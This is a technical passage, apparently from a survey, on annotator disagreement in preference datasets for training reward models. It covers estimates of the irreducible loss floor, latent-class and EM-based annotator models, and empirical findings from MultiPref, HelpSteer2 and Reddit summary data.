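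Any such calculation needs each item's label probabilities, and three votes leave them very uncertain. The plug-in estimate treats the observed shares as the true probabilities. NSB, a Bayesian estimator designed for small samples, usually gives higher entropies. A third estimator, a form of empirical Bayes, uses the whole dataset to estimate how common unanimous and contested items are, then adjusts each item's probabilities. For example, a three-to-one vote on a preference pair could come from a true split of 95–5 or 60–40, and the 60–40 split is more likely if contested pairs are common in the dataset. Inoshita expected this estimator's entropies to fall between those of the other two, and they did with seven emotion classes but not with four.

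With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the classifier's error rate was 38.8%. The estimated Bayes error was 25.8% with the plug-in method and 39.1% with NSB. The classifier's error rate could therefore fall by up to 13 percentage points if the plug-in estimate is right, but not at all if the NSB estimate is right.

Inoshita also split each text's annotators into two sets, one for estimating the floor and the other for scoring the classifier. Without this split, a prediction that copied the observed shares of four annotators would appear to beat the floor when scored on the same four votes. With the split, the irreducible share of the classifier's error ranged from 38% to 103%, depending on the estimator and on whether it was designed to remove annotation mistakes. A share above 100% can't be right, and Inoshita treats it as a warning of a problem in the comparison.

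The only claim that held up across the tested settings was that at least about 33% of the error is irreducible. Even this claim depends on a model of annotation mistakes in which each annotator sometimes answers at random and otherwise draws answers from a distribution shared by everyone. In this model, an annotator with stable but unusual tastes would probably look like a careless one, so removing apparent mistakes may also remove sincere disagreement.

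Estimates also varied when Inoshita treated each emotion as a separate yes-or-no question. The plug-in estimate of the average Bayes error was 2.7%, a bias-corrected estimate was 3.7%, and the NSB estimate was 11.2%. The estimators of Ishida and colleagues and of Ushio and colleagues both matched the plug-in estimate. Isotonic calibration made little difference because the soft labels and the labels used to calibrate them came from the same few votes. A floor estimated from preference data with three or four annotators per pair is therefore hard to interpret unless it is reported with a similar range of estimates.

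### What two labels per pair can show

Two labels are too few to estimate the choice probability of a particular pair, but they are enough to estimate how often annotators disagree. Two random annotators disagree on a pair with probability $2p(1-p)$. If a researcher collects two labels for each of many pairs, the share of pairs with conflicting labels estimates the average of this quantity without any small-sample bias. That in turn limits the floor:

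| Share of pairs with conflicting labels | Loss floor | Bayes error |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.139 to 0.207 | 5% to 10% |
| 30% | 0.416 to 0.477 | 18% to 30% |
| 42% | 0.582 to 0.611 | 30% to 42% |

In each row, the loss floor is highest when every pair has the same split and lowest when every pair is either unanimous or evenly split. The Bayes error is lowest in the first case and highest in the second. When disagreement is common, the range of possible loss floors is narrow, so two labels per pair can determine the floor to within a few hundredths of a nat.

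Two labels can also show how much a particular model has left to learn. Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) illustrate this with a coin in *Experts Don't Cheat*. A model may predict heads with 50% probability because the coin is fair, or because it can't distinguish between two coins with opposite biases. One toss per coin can't separate these cases, but two tosses can, because a biased coin tends to land the same way twice.

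Their method trains a model to predict two labels for the same input, and lets it see the first label when predicting the second. They call this cheating. If the model has learned the true probability, the first label is no help. If it hasn't, the first label contains useful information, and the amount by which the prediction changes measures the gap. For a response $y$ to input $x$, the measure is:

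$$V(y\mid x)=q(y\mid x)\,\big[q(y\mid y,x)-q(y\mid x)\big]$$

Here $q(y\mid x)$ is the predicted probability of $y$, and $q(y\mid y,x)$ is the predicted probability of $y$ given that another annotator chose $y$. Johnson and colleagues prove that if the model is calibrated on pairs of labels, $V$ equals the average squared difference between its prediction and the true probability.

Suppose a model predicts 0.7 for the longer answer on every pair. If annotators split seven to three on each pair, a first vote for the longer answer leaves the prediction for the second vote at 0.7, and $V$ is zero. If everyone prefers the longer answer on 70% of pairs and the shorter one on the rest, the same first vote raises the prediction to 1. $V$ is then 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and all the model's uncertainty comes from what it hasn't learned.

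Johnson and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10H and on a harder version with scrambled pixels and extra classes. The table compares the squared error that each method predicted for its own probabilities with the actual squared error:

| Method | CIFAR-10H, predicted | CIFAR-10H, actual | Harder version, predicted | Harder version, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best two-label model | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
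| Eight separate networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |

The second method measures how much eight separately trained networks disagree. It missed most of the error, because networks of the same kind can all fail to learn the same thing. Agreement among several reward models is therefore weak evidence that they have reached the floor. With the two-label method, some models overfitted and produced negative values of $V$, which a calibrated model can't do, so the researchers added a penalty on negative values. For binary labels, they also give a correction that remains valid when the model is badly calibrated, but it requires a separate set of items with two labels each.

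Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, extend the idea to any number of labels. They ask how the true probabilities are distributed across all the items that a model treats alike. They use $k$ independent labels per item to estimate the first $k$ moments of this distribution, which are the averages of $p$, $p^2$ and so on up to $p^k$. Two moments are enough for disagreement rates, because $2p(1-p)$ contains no power higher than $p^2$. Entropy isn't a polynomial, so a precise estimate needs more labels.

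In an experiment with CIFAR-10H, researchers took a network trained on one label per image, grouped images by its predictions, and used several labels per image to estimate the average entropy in each group. The estimates improved with more labels per image, and going beyond two clearly helped. The images for which the model had the most left to learn mostly showed objects from odd angles or in close-up, and people recognized them easily. The images with the most unpredictable labels were mainly blurry or ambiguous.

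This method works on a trained model, so a developer could apply it to a reward model without relabeling the whole training set. Suppose the model is calibrated and predicts about 0.7 for a large group of held-out pairs, with a loss of 0.611 nats. The developer collects two labels for each of 1,000 of these pairs. If 42% of them get conflicting labels, the model has learned all it can about the group. If only 30% do, the floor for the group is between 0.416 and 0.477 nats, and at least 0.134 nats of the loss comes from the model. The standard error of the disagreement rate would be about 1.5 percentage points.

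The two labels have to be independent. If the second annotator sees the first one's answer and tends to copy it, conflicting labels become rarer, which makes real disagreement look like something the model failed to learn. The labels should also come from different, randomly chosen people, because one person's two answers may match only because that person's tastes are stable.

Using different people also means that these methods measure total label uncertainty without identifying its cause. Asking 50 people instead of two would give a better estimate of how many choose the long Paris answer. But Saravanan and colleagues proved that no number of anonymous votes can show whether the others have a lasting preference for the short one, waver, or don't care.

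## Models that sort annotators into hidden groups

A dataset that records which annotator gave each answer can show patterns that vote totals don't. Someone who picks the long Paris answer because they like detail will probably pick the longer answer about Rome too, while someone who was wavering may not. Latent-class models use these patterns to assign annotators to unobserved groups with similar choices, and treat the variation within each group as noise. How much real disagreement they find depends on what a deviation can represent in the model, and in the oldest models it can represent only a mistake.

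### When every deviation counts as an error

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often observers make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the true answers. The manual for Stan, a statistical modeling language, writes their model with three sets of unknowns:

- the true category of each item
- how common each category is
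- the probability that each observer gives each answer, for every true category

The true category of a preference pair is the response that is actually better. The model can estimate error rates without an answer key because several annotators label the same pairs. An annotator who usually agrees with the others gets a low error rate, and their votes count for more.

This works badly if people want different things. Suppose ten annotators judge hundreds of pairs like the Paris one, shown in random order. Seven always choose the long answer and three always choose the short one. The model can fit these votes perfectly by treating the long answer as correct every time, the seven as always right, and the three as always wrong. If one of the three then judges a new pair alone and picks the short answer, the model counts that sincere preference as evidence for the long answer and labels the long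 answer as better.

The model also doesn't account for some items being harder than others. *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) adds item-level effects for difficulty, for how well an item separates good raters from poor ones, and for guessing. A mistake on a hard item then counts against an annotator less than a mistake on an easy one, but each item still has one correct category.

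Some recent preference methods still assume a single correct answer and estimate how likely each label is to be wrong. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes annotation in two stages. The annotator first chooses according to their true intention, with Bradley-Terry probability $p$, and then something such as a distraction flips the label with probability $\varepsilon$. The recorded choice probability is therefore $\tilde p = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p)$, as with the random flips in the ROPO experiments.

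FA-DPO estimates a separate flip rate $\varepsilon$ for each pair, whereas Robust DPO uses one rate for the whole dataset. FA-DPO estimates the rate with a logistic regression on the lengths of the responses, how predictable their wording is to the language model, and the gap between their scores. As $\varepsilon$ approaches one half, the pair loses its influence on training. Above one half, training pushes the model toward the response the annotator rejected.

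However, the data show only $\tilde p$. If 70% of annotators choose the long answer, $p$ could be 100% with 30% flips, 90% with 25% flips, or 70% with no flips. Xu and colleagues prove that training recovers the clean preferences if the flip rates are right, and that the flip estimates converge if the preference probabilities are right. Neither result guarantees that a model learning both from scratch will divide the disagreement correctly between preferences and flips. That division depends on the chosen features and the form of the regression.

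Xu and colleagues tested the method by flipping 40% of the labels in UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by an AI model, and training Pythia-1B, a small language model, on the result. DPO predicted 51.9% of clean test labels correctly, and FA-DPO predicted 70.8%. FA-DPO's estimated flip probabilities had a correlation of 0.935 with the real ones. But the flips came from a logistic model like the one FA-DPO fits. If 30% of people sincerely preferred the shorter answer whenever the lengths differed a lot, the same regression could fit their labels as a flip rate that rises with the length difference, and training would remove their preference.

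### What a second answer from the same person adds

Models with groups can treat a minority's choices as accurate reflections of its own taste. The evidence for such groups is easiest to see with two answers per person. In the earlier example, two equal camps choose the longer answer 90% and 10% of the time. Suppose each annotator judges the Paris pair and a similar pair about Rome. Within either camp, the chance that someone chooses the longer answer both times or the shorter answer both times is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. If everyone tossed a coin instead, it would be 50%.

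| | Two equal camps | Coin-flippers |
|---|---|---|
| Long answer wins on Paris | 50% | 50% |
| Long answer wins on Rome | 50% | 50% |
| Answers from two different people match | 50% | 50% |
| Two answers from one person match | 82% | 50% |

Only the last row differs, and computing it requires knowing who gave which answer. Without that information, no number of votes can distinguish camps from coin tossing. With it, the test needs little data. If 20 people each judge both pairs, a researcher who infers camps from 14 or more matches will miss them about 5% of the time when they exist, and will wrongly infer them about 6% of the time when everyone tosses coins.

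People could have firm preferences and still produce a match rate of 50%, however. Someone might firmly prefer the long Paris answer and the short Rome answer for reasons unrelated to length. If such preferences follow no common pattern across pairs, one person's choices on different pairs will look random. Detecting these preferences requires asking the same person the same question again.

### One round of expectation-maximization

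Real annotators are not labeled by group, so a model has to estimate the groups and their preferences together. The usual method is expectation-maximization (EM), the algorithm named in Dawid and Skene's title. It alternates between two steps. The E-step calculates the probability that each annotator belongs to each group, given the current estimate of the groups' preferences. The M-step uses those probabilities as weights to update that estimate.

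Suppose the current guess is that two groups of equal size choose the longer answer 90% and 10% of the time. An annotator judges three pairs and answers 1, 1, 0, where 1 means the longer answer. The probability of these answers is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 in the group that likes long answers and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 in the other. The probability that the annotator likes long answers is therefore:

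$$\frac{0.081}{0.081+0.009} = 0.9$$

Now add three more annotators:

| Answers | Probability of belonging to the long-answer group |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.999 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.9 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.001 |

In the M-step, every annotator counts toward both groups in proportion to these probabilities. The probabilities add up to 2, so the long-answer group still has half of the four annotators. Its weighted share of long choices is about 4.9 out of 6, or 82%, so the guess of 90% was too high. Repeating both steps until the estimates settle gives about 79% for this group and 21% for the other.

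EM fails when each person gives only one answer. Suppose the votes split evenly and the starting guess is again 90% and 10%. Everyone who chose the longer answer gets a 0.9 probability of belonging to the long-answer group, and everyone else gets 0.1. The weighted share of long choices in that group is then exactly 90%, so the algorithm converges immediately. It returns two clearly separated groups, but the separation comes entirely from the researcher's starting guess. A starting guess of 70% and 30% would also come back unchanged.

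Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, apply the same algorithm to language models. Their method, EM-DPO, starts with $K$ copies of one model, one for each group. If $\eta_k$ is the estimated size of group $k$ and $P_k$ is the probability that its model gives to an annotator's choice, the E-step for annotator $i$ is:

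$$\gamma_{i,k} = \frac{\eta_k \prod_j P_k(\text{choice } j)}{\sum_{\ell} \eta_\ell \prod_j P_\ell(\text{choice } j)}$$

The M-step sets the size of each group $k$ to the average of $\gamma_{i,k}$ over annotators. It also trains each group's copy of the model by DPO on all annotators' choices, weighting annotator $i$'s choices by $\gamma_{i,k}$. Another procedure can then combine the trained copies into one model that limits how badly any group fares.

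Chidambaram and colleagues contrast this with MaxMin-RLHF, an earlier method that puts each annotator in a single group. MaxMin-RLHF learns a reward model for each group and trains the language model to raise the reward of whichever group has the lowest. MiCRo, the mixture of Bradley-Terry models from Shen and colleagues, can sort judgments by context instead of by person, so one annotator's choices could fall into several groups.

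### When two-way choices are enough

Chidambaram and colleagues report that two-way choices do not identify people's hidden preferences, while choices among three responses do. The 82% match rate came entirely from two-way choices, but it is compatible with their result because the two settings differ in how many answers each person gives.

They assume that an annotator's score for a response is a weighted sum of its features, such as relevance and style, and that the weights $\beta$ vary from person to person. They aim to recover how these weights are distributed in the population. Their proof for two-way choices uses the mirror-image camps described earlier. Half the population has weights $\beta$ and the other half has $-\beta$, so their pooled votes always split 50/50. The proof applies to the case where infinitely many people each give a single answer.

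A third option breaks this symmetry. Suppose people choose their favorite from a short, a medium and a long Paris answer. One camp prefers the longer of two neighboring lengths with nine-to-one odds, and the other prefers the shorter with the same odds.

| Favorite of the three | Camp that likes length | Camp that likes brevity | Both together | Coin-flippers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1% | 89% | 45% | 33% |
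| Medium | 10% | 10% | 10% | 33% |
| Long | 89% | 1% | 45% | 33% |

The medium answer is a compromise that few people put first, even though it ties with each of the others in a two-way vote. Asking each person to choose once among all three is enough to show this. A low share for the medium answer could also mean that it is badly written, but then it would lose the two-way votes. The theorem therefore requires that the responses' features vary widely, that people's tastes be unrelated to which prompts and responses they see, and that extreme tastes not be too common. Chidambaram and colleagues take it from a 2012 econometrics paper by Fox and colleagues.

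They also show that two-way choices can identify one person's weights if that person judges enough sufficiently different pairs. The number of pairs has to grow with the number of features, which could be very large for a realistic reward model. The calculation also uses the person's exact choice probability for each pair, which a single answer doesn't provide. Finding every person's weights is much harder than finding how weights are distributed across the population.

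For the population, two linked answers per person are enough in principle. Take one feature, and let two pairs differ on it by small amounts $a$ and $b$. Since $\sigma(t)$ is close to $\tfrac12+\tfrac t4$ near zero, the probability that a random person picks the first response both times is approximately:

$$\frac14 + \frac{(a+b)\,\mathbb{E}[\beta]}{8} + \frac{ab\,\mathbb{E}[\beta^2]}{16}$$

Single answers give the averages of the odd powers of $\beta$, which are all zero for mirror-image camps. They give no information about the average of $\beta^2$, which is large if the camps have strong tastes and zero if everyone is indifferent. Linking each person's answers gives the average of $\beta^2$, and larger differences between responses give the averages of higher even powers. Under the theorem's other conditions, these averages determine the whole distribution if a person's answers depend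 on each other only through their tastes.

Chidambaram and colleagues sometimes say their negative result covers any finite number of two-way answers per person, which is more than they prove. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) call rankings of three or more responses necessary without mentioning the number of answers per person. Such rankings are necessary only if each person answers once or the dataset no longer shows which answers came from the same person.

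The experiments in the paper illustrate both situations. One used phrases from a personality questionnaire and simulated people with three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each simulated person made a single choice. The table shows how often the best of the resulting models predicted each personality's preferences:

| Training method | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
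|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO with two-way choices | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO with three-way choices | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models with known personalities | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices helped with the opposite personalities, as the theory predicts, but the results were still almost 20 points below those of the models given the annotators' identities, which also had plenty of data. Identifiability describes what could be learned from unlimited data, and the practical gain here was modest.

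The other experiment used two-way choices but gave each simulated person 32 questions from international opinion polls. The 1,500 people in the training set came from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, and EM-DPO was not given their countries. It was more accurate than a single DPO model for Britain (71.0% versus 68.1%) and Pakistan (76.7% versus 75.4%), but less accurate for Indonesia (by 1.7 points) and Mexico (by 0.7). Its average margin in favor of the chosen answer was larger than the single model's for all four countries.

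The simulation also turned people's lasting disagreement into random noise in individual answers, so no method could have recovered it. In the original poll, 84% of Mexicans supported using the army against drug traffickers and 13% opposed it. Each simulated Mexican drew an answer at random from these percentages, independently of their other answers. Real opponents of the policy probably hold related views on other questions and would give the same answer next week.

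Three-way choices have a similar limitation. The distribution of tastes can be inferred from them only because the model assumes in advance how random each person's choices are. Three-way votes, like two-way votes, would be the same if every judgment came from a different person with scores that never change.

### Groups that also contain careless people

A model that sorts annotators into groups must still account for annotators who don't pay attention. The model in *NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) does both. Each group has its own correct answer for every item. An annotator gives their group's answer with a probability that measures their competence, and otherwise answers according to a personal habit, such as favoring one label. The model estimates the groups' answers and the annotators' competence together.

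In a simulation with 150 annotators, one fifth of whom formed a minority, NUTMEG's estimates of their competence had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true values. The correlation was 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that assumes one correct answer per item. MACE can rate careful members of a minority as poor annotators.

How well NUTMEG recovers the minority's views depends on how many of its members judge each item. This table shows its accuracy when the groups truly disagreed on 20% of items and annotators answered carelessly 10% of the time:

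| Minority's share of annotators | 3 labels per item | 5 labels per item | 15 labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62% | 72% | 89% |
| 20% | 74% | 85% | 99% |
| 30% | 83% | 92% | 100% |
| 50% | 91% | 98% | 100% |

The groups agreed on 80% of items, so a researcher who assumed that the minority shared the majority's view would be right about 80% of the time. NUTMEG does worse than that with a 10% minority and five labels per item. It also tends to overestimate disagreement when the groups rarely differ and underestimate it when they nearly always do, so its estimates need the most caution in those cases.

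NUTMEG requires a group label for each annotator. Ivey and colleagues suggest that groups inferred from behavior could be used instead, but they tested only known groups. On real politeness ratings, language models trained on NUTMEG's output predicted new annotators' answers better than models trained on raw or majority labels when groups were based on age, gender or education, but not when they were based on race. On offensiveness ratings, there was no significant difference. Ivey and colleagues found that many disagreements about offensiveness had little to do with demographics. For example, whether someone finds a compliment with a swear word offensive depends on how they feel about swearing. NUTMEG allows only one correct answer per group, so it treats such disagreements within a group as errors.

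### Predicting a spread of scores without groups

Another approach does without groups and predicts how much the scores for a response vary. An ordinary reward model can express disagreement only by bringing two scores closer together, so a response that divides people can look the same as one that everyone finds mediocre. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proposed in 2023, predicts a distribution of scores for each response instead. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a common version in which each response has an average score $r$ and a standard deviation $s$. If scores follow normal distributions, the choice probability is:

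$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \Phi\left(\frac{r_1-r_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2}}\right)$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which is similar in shape to the logistic function. Adding a constant to every average leaves all the probabilities unchanged, and so does doubling every average and standard deviation. Preference pairs therefore can't determine the size of the spread, even with several annotators per pair.

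Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two questions about individual responses, which they call anchors. For example, annotators could say whether a response is at least acceptable and whether it is good. The percentages of yes answers to the two questions determine the average and standard deviation of the response's score. In this example, a response is acceptable if it scores above 0 and good if it scores above 1. If 84% of judgments call the long Paris answer acceptable and 50% call it good, its average score is 1 and its standard deviation is 1. If only 69% call it acceptable and 50% still call it good, the average is again 1 but the standard deviation is 2.

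In the experiments on real data, however, the anchors came from an existing reward model or from language models acting as judges, not from people. The thresholds were based on where each score fell among all the scores. A judge that gives a response one fixed score has no spread of opinion, so the variation that the anchors add to the estimate mostly reflects how hard that judge is to predict from the text. The standard deviation may be useful for training, but it isn't a direct measure of how much people disagree.

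The practical results were mostly good. Fang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer3, a dataset with several labels per pair. Anchors from a language-model judge raised accuracy from 78.7% to 83.8% on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. On PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences, accuracy rose from 60.3% to 61.4%, and log loss fell from 0.932 to 0.742. The new loss is clearly better but still worse than that of always guessing 50/50, so we can learn little from it about the people whose preferences are in the benchmark. With MultiPref as the training data instead, the same type of anchor gave slightly lower PPE-P accuracy than an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, at 58.2% against 59.3%.

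A spread also doesn't show who disagrees with whom. If one group likes long answers and another likes short ones, people who give the long Paris answer a high score will give the short one a low score. The formula can't represent this pattern because it treats the two scores as independent. It also doesn't show whether the spread comes from differences between people or from one person judging differently on different days.

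### Choosing the number of groups

The number of groups chosen for a latent-class model affects how much disagreement it classifies as noise. Suppose people's chances of choosing the long Paris answer are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and a model sorts them perfectly by taste into groups of equal size.

| Number of groups | Average entropy within groups |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.562 |
| 4 | 0.519 |
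| Every person separate | 0.500 |

With two groups, 0.062 nats of the apparent noise comes from differences between people. No number of groups is correct here, because the population isn't divided into groups. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences probably lie on a continuum, but defend discrete types as a useful approximation.

They choose the number of groups by testing on people whose preferences they know well. This gave four groups for both datasets, although they had built one dataset from three personalities. Accuracy showed no trend as the number of groups changed, so they based the choice on the size of the score margins. EM can stop at a poor solution, depending on where it starts. A researcher who reports how many groups there are should therefore check whether the same groups appear from different starting points and in different halves of the data.

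### Careless habits that resemble a camp

Linking each annotator's answers can show that they choose consistently, but not that they care about the choice. Suppose 20% of annotators always click the longer answer without reading it, and everyone else is undecided. One person's answers to two pairs then match 60% of the time, compared with 52% for two different people. A latent-class model would correctly detect a group that favors length. In the EM example, someone who clicked the longer answer three times out of three had a 0.999 probability of belonging to the long-answer group, compared with 0.9 for someone who made one exception, so the careless annotators would look like the group's most committed members.

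The personal habits that NUTMEG models could account for an annotator who always clicks the first option, but not for one who always clicks the longer option, which is sometimes first and sometimes second. A direct check would be to include a few pairs in which the longer answer is plainly wrong, such as one that names Lyon as the capital of France. Annotators who like detail should reject that answer, while those who click on length will still choose it.

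### Taste and consistency

Even when annotators are attentive and have stable preferences, their choices may not show how strong those preferences are, a problem economists know from studying consumer choices. In the usual models, a person's choices depend on the strength of their tastes divided by the randomness in their judgments, so someone with strong tastes and erratic judgment can make the same choices as someone with mild tastes and steady judgment. Hess and Rose (2012), in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, asked whether a model can tell variation in tastes from variation in consistency, which economists call scale.

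In *Correlation and scale in mixed logit models*, Hess and Train (2017) argue that latent-class models, including a type designed to adjust for scale, cannot separate differences in scale (how consistently people choose) from other sources of correlation among preference coefficients. They credit Hess and Rose with pointing out this problem, and say that numerous published papers incorrectly claim to have made the separation.

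Consider three annotators who weigh accuracy and brevity differently:

| | Weight on accuracy | Weight on brevity | Picks a more accurate answer of equal length | Picks a briefer answer of equal accuracy | Picks accuracy when it costs brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 1 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| Ben | 4 | 2 | 98% | 88% | 88% |
| Cleo | 1 | 2 | 73% | 88% | 27% |

Ben may care twice as much as Ana about everything, or he may share her tastes and be half as erratic. Their choices fit both descriptions. Cleo's tastes must differ from theirs, because no change in consistency could turn a 73% preference for accuracy into a 27% one. We can therefore learn about the ratio of a person's weights from their choices, but we can't separate the size of those weights from the person's consistency.

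A latent-class model could put Ana and Ben in separate groups even though they favor the same response on every pair. If they judge the pair in the last column equally often, giving the model the annotator's identity lowers the best possible loss by 0.018 nats, so the split would improve the fit. For Ana and Cleo, the reduction is 0.111 nats. A better fit with annotator identities therefore shows that people differ, but not that they favor different responses. A simple safeguard is to check whether the groups ever favor opposite responses.

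A researcher's modeling choices can also create apparent differences. Davis, Burton and Kragt, in *Scale Heterogeneity and Its Implications for Discrete Choice Analysis*, used data from two choice experiments to show that reported tastes can change with an arbitrary decision about how to fix the scale. The same issue now arises in preference training, where MixDPO learns how sensitivity to differences between responses varies across the population, and other methods fit a scale to each comparison. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) does not assume that its fitted scale measures annotation noise, because disagreement can also come from unclear tasks or legitimate differences in preference. It also finds that variation in response length can change the fitted scale even when preference strength stays the same.

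## What datasets with several annotators per pair show

Few public preference datasets record several people's choices about the same pair. Those that do let researchers see how often people disagree, and about what, without training a model. Much of the evidence comes from two of them, MultiPref and HelpSteer2.

For each of MultiPref's 10,461 pairs, two crowdworkers and two experts with a graduate degree in a relevant field judged whether one response was clearly better, slightly better, or tied with the other. For HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each response separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale, so an annotator's preference is the difference between two ratings.

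### How often annotators disagree

*Diverging Preferences* analyzes the individual answers in both datasets. The researchers called a pair diverging if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them had more than a slight preference.

| | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | about 10,000 | about 12,000 |
| Annotators per pair | 4 | 3 to 5 |
| Diverging pairs | 39% | 24% |
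| Pairs with significant preferences on both sides | 11% | 15% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.268 | 0.389 |

Cohen's kappa measures agreement, corrected for chance. It is 1 if annotators always give the same answer and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by answering at random in the same proportions. The weighted version weights each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two answers on the scale, so two opposite strong preferences count sixteen times as much as two neighboring answers. Both values in the table are low.

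The 39% is not the chance that two people disagree, because a pair with more annotators is more likely to include a dissenter. If one annotator in ten dissented on every pair, two random annotators would disagree on 18% of pairs, while a group of three would include at least one dissenter on 27% and a group of four on 34%. Part of the difference between MultiPref and HelpSteer2 may therefore come from MultiPref having more annotators on most pairs. Strong disagreements, by contrast, are more common in HelpSteer2, although a two-point difference between its ratings may not mean the same as the answer "clearly better" in MultiPref.

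The 39% also leaves out mild disagreements and cases where some annotators prefer a response and the others see a tie. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that ties make up 26% of all annotations in MultiPref, after removing pairs with very long texts.

Jha compared MultiPref's crowdworkers with its experts and found that the two groups disagreed substantially about individual pairs but produced the same ranking of the six language models that wrote the responses. Individual disagreements can cancel out when each model's score is an average over many pairs, so matching rankings are poor evidence that people agree. The match also depended on the small number of models. Jha estimates that the same amount of disagreement would change a ranking of ten models 86% of the time.

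MultiPref also identifies its 227 annotators, so researchers can look for unusual ones. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates how reliable each annotator is and gives less weight to the unreliable ones during training. It found a large group with high reliability and a sizeable tail with low reliability. Using these weights raised the win rate of a Llama model on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark with an AI judge, from 39.3% to 44.4%. Some of the annotators in the tail may well be careless, but the method, like Dawid and Skene's model, can also give a low reliability score to someone with firm minority tastes.

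### What the contested pairs are about

*Diverging Preferences* sorts the causes of annotator disagreement into ten categories in four classes, based on a reading of 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of the researchers then labeled 50 new pairs from each dataset to check whether they could apply the categories consistently.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
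| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety concerns | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, mistakes or broken output | 14% | 24% |

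Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. One prompt asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response listed factors to consider in 356 words, while the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. In one example of an unclear task, a user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server in the first person, and the other imitated its command prompt.

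More than 75% of the disagreements involve factors such as style or an unclear prompt, so the researchers conclude that most come from individual tastes rather than annotation errors. A reader can usually see why someone might prefer either response. The finding is good evidence against treating every minority vote as a mistake.

It is weaker evidence that the annotators have different lasting tastes. The categories describe how two responses differ, and the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts. If one annotator picks the long necklace answer and another picks the short one, the pair counts as a disagreement about verbosity, even if both would choose differently tomorrow. No annotator judged the same pair twice, so we can't check whether they would. The researchers also applied the categories only to contested pairs, so we don't know how often responses differ in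 length when annotators agree. If they do so around 40% of the time there too, length may have little to do with the disagreement.

The frequencies are imprecise. With samples of 50 to 100 pairs, a frequency of 20% has a standard error of four to six percentage points, and the three labelers agreed only moderately on the full set of causes for a pair (kappa just under 0.6). A pair can have several causes, so the columns add up to about 160%, an average of about 1.6 candidate causes per contested pair.

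The table also shows how much the causes of disagreement depend on the prompts. Disputes over safety and how to refuse are common in MultiPref but absent from the HelpSteer2 sample. MultiPref takes some of its prompts from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, whereas HelpSteer2's annotators were told to flag unsafe content. A refusal to discuss how to punish a pet is more likely to divide people by their values than a choice between headings and bullet points. Two datasets with the same loss floor could therefore differ greatly in how much of their disagreement concerns values.

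### From an agreement rate to a loss floor

Many studies report how often two annotators agree. An agreement rate of $a$ means that a share $1-a$ of pairs would get conflicting labels, so it limits the loss floor in the same way as two labels per pair. The upper limit, for equally contested pairs, is the entropy of a choice with probability:

$$p = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

The loss is at its lower limit, $2(1-a)\times 0.693$ nats for an agreement rate of $a$, when annotators split evenly on some pairs and are unanimous on the rest. Agreement of 70% therefore gives a range of 0.416 to 0.477 nats, the same as conflicting labels on 30% of pairs.

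A dataset of summaries of Reddit posts, which OpenAI released in 2020, shows how much agreement can vary within one task. Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give agreement rates for several situations, which convert as follows:

| Comparison | Agreement | Loss floor |
|---|---|---|
| Two summaries by the same model | about 65% | 0.485 to 0.535 |
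| Whole dataset | 72% | 0.388 to 0.453 |
| A model's summary and a human-written one | about 80% | 0.277 to 0.352 |
| After the judges discuss their answers | about 95% | 0.069 to 0.119 |

Gooding and Mansoor argue that agreement depends heavily on the difference in quality between the two texts. Comparing a model's summaries with each other instead of with human ones can raise the floor by about 0.2 nats, even if the judges' tastes stay the same. The last row is harder to interpret. Discussion can correct oversights, in which case much of the original disagreement was error, but it can also lead people to give in. Either way, the judges' answers are no longer independent, so a floor of around 0.1 nats applies to negotiated verdicts and not to what a single annotator would choose.

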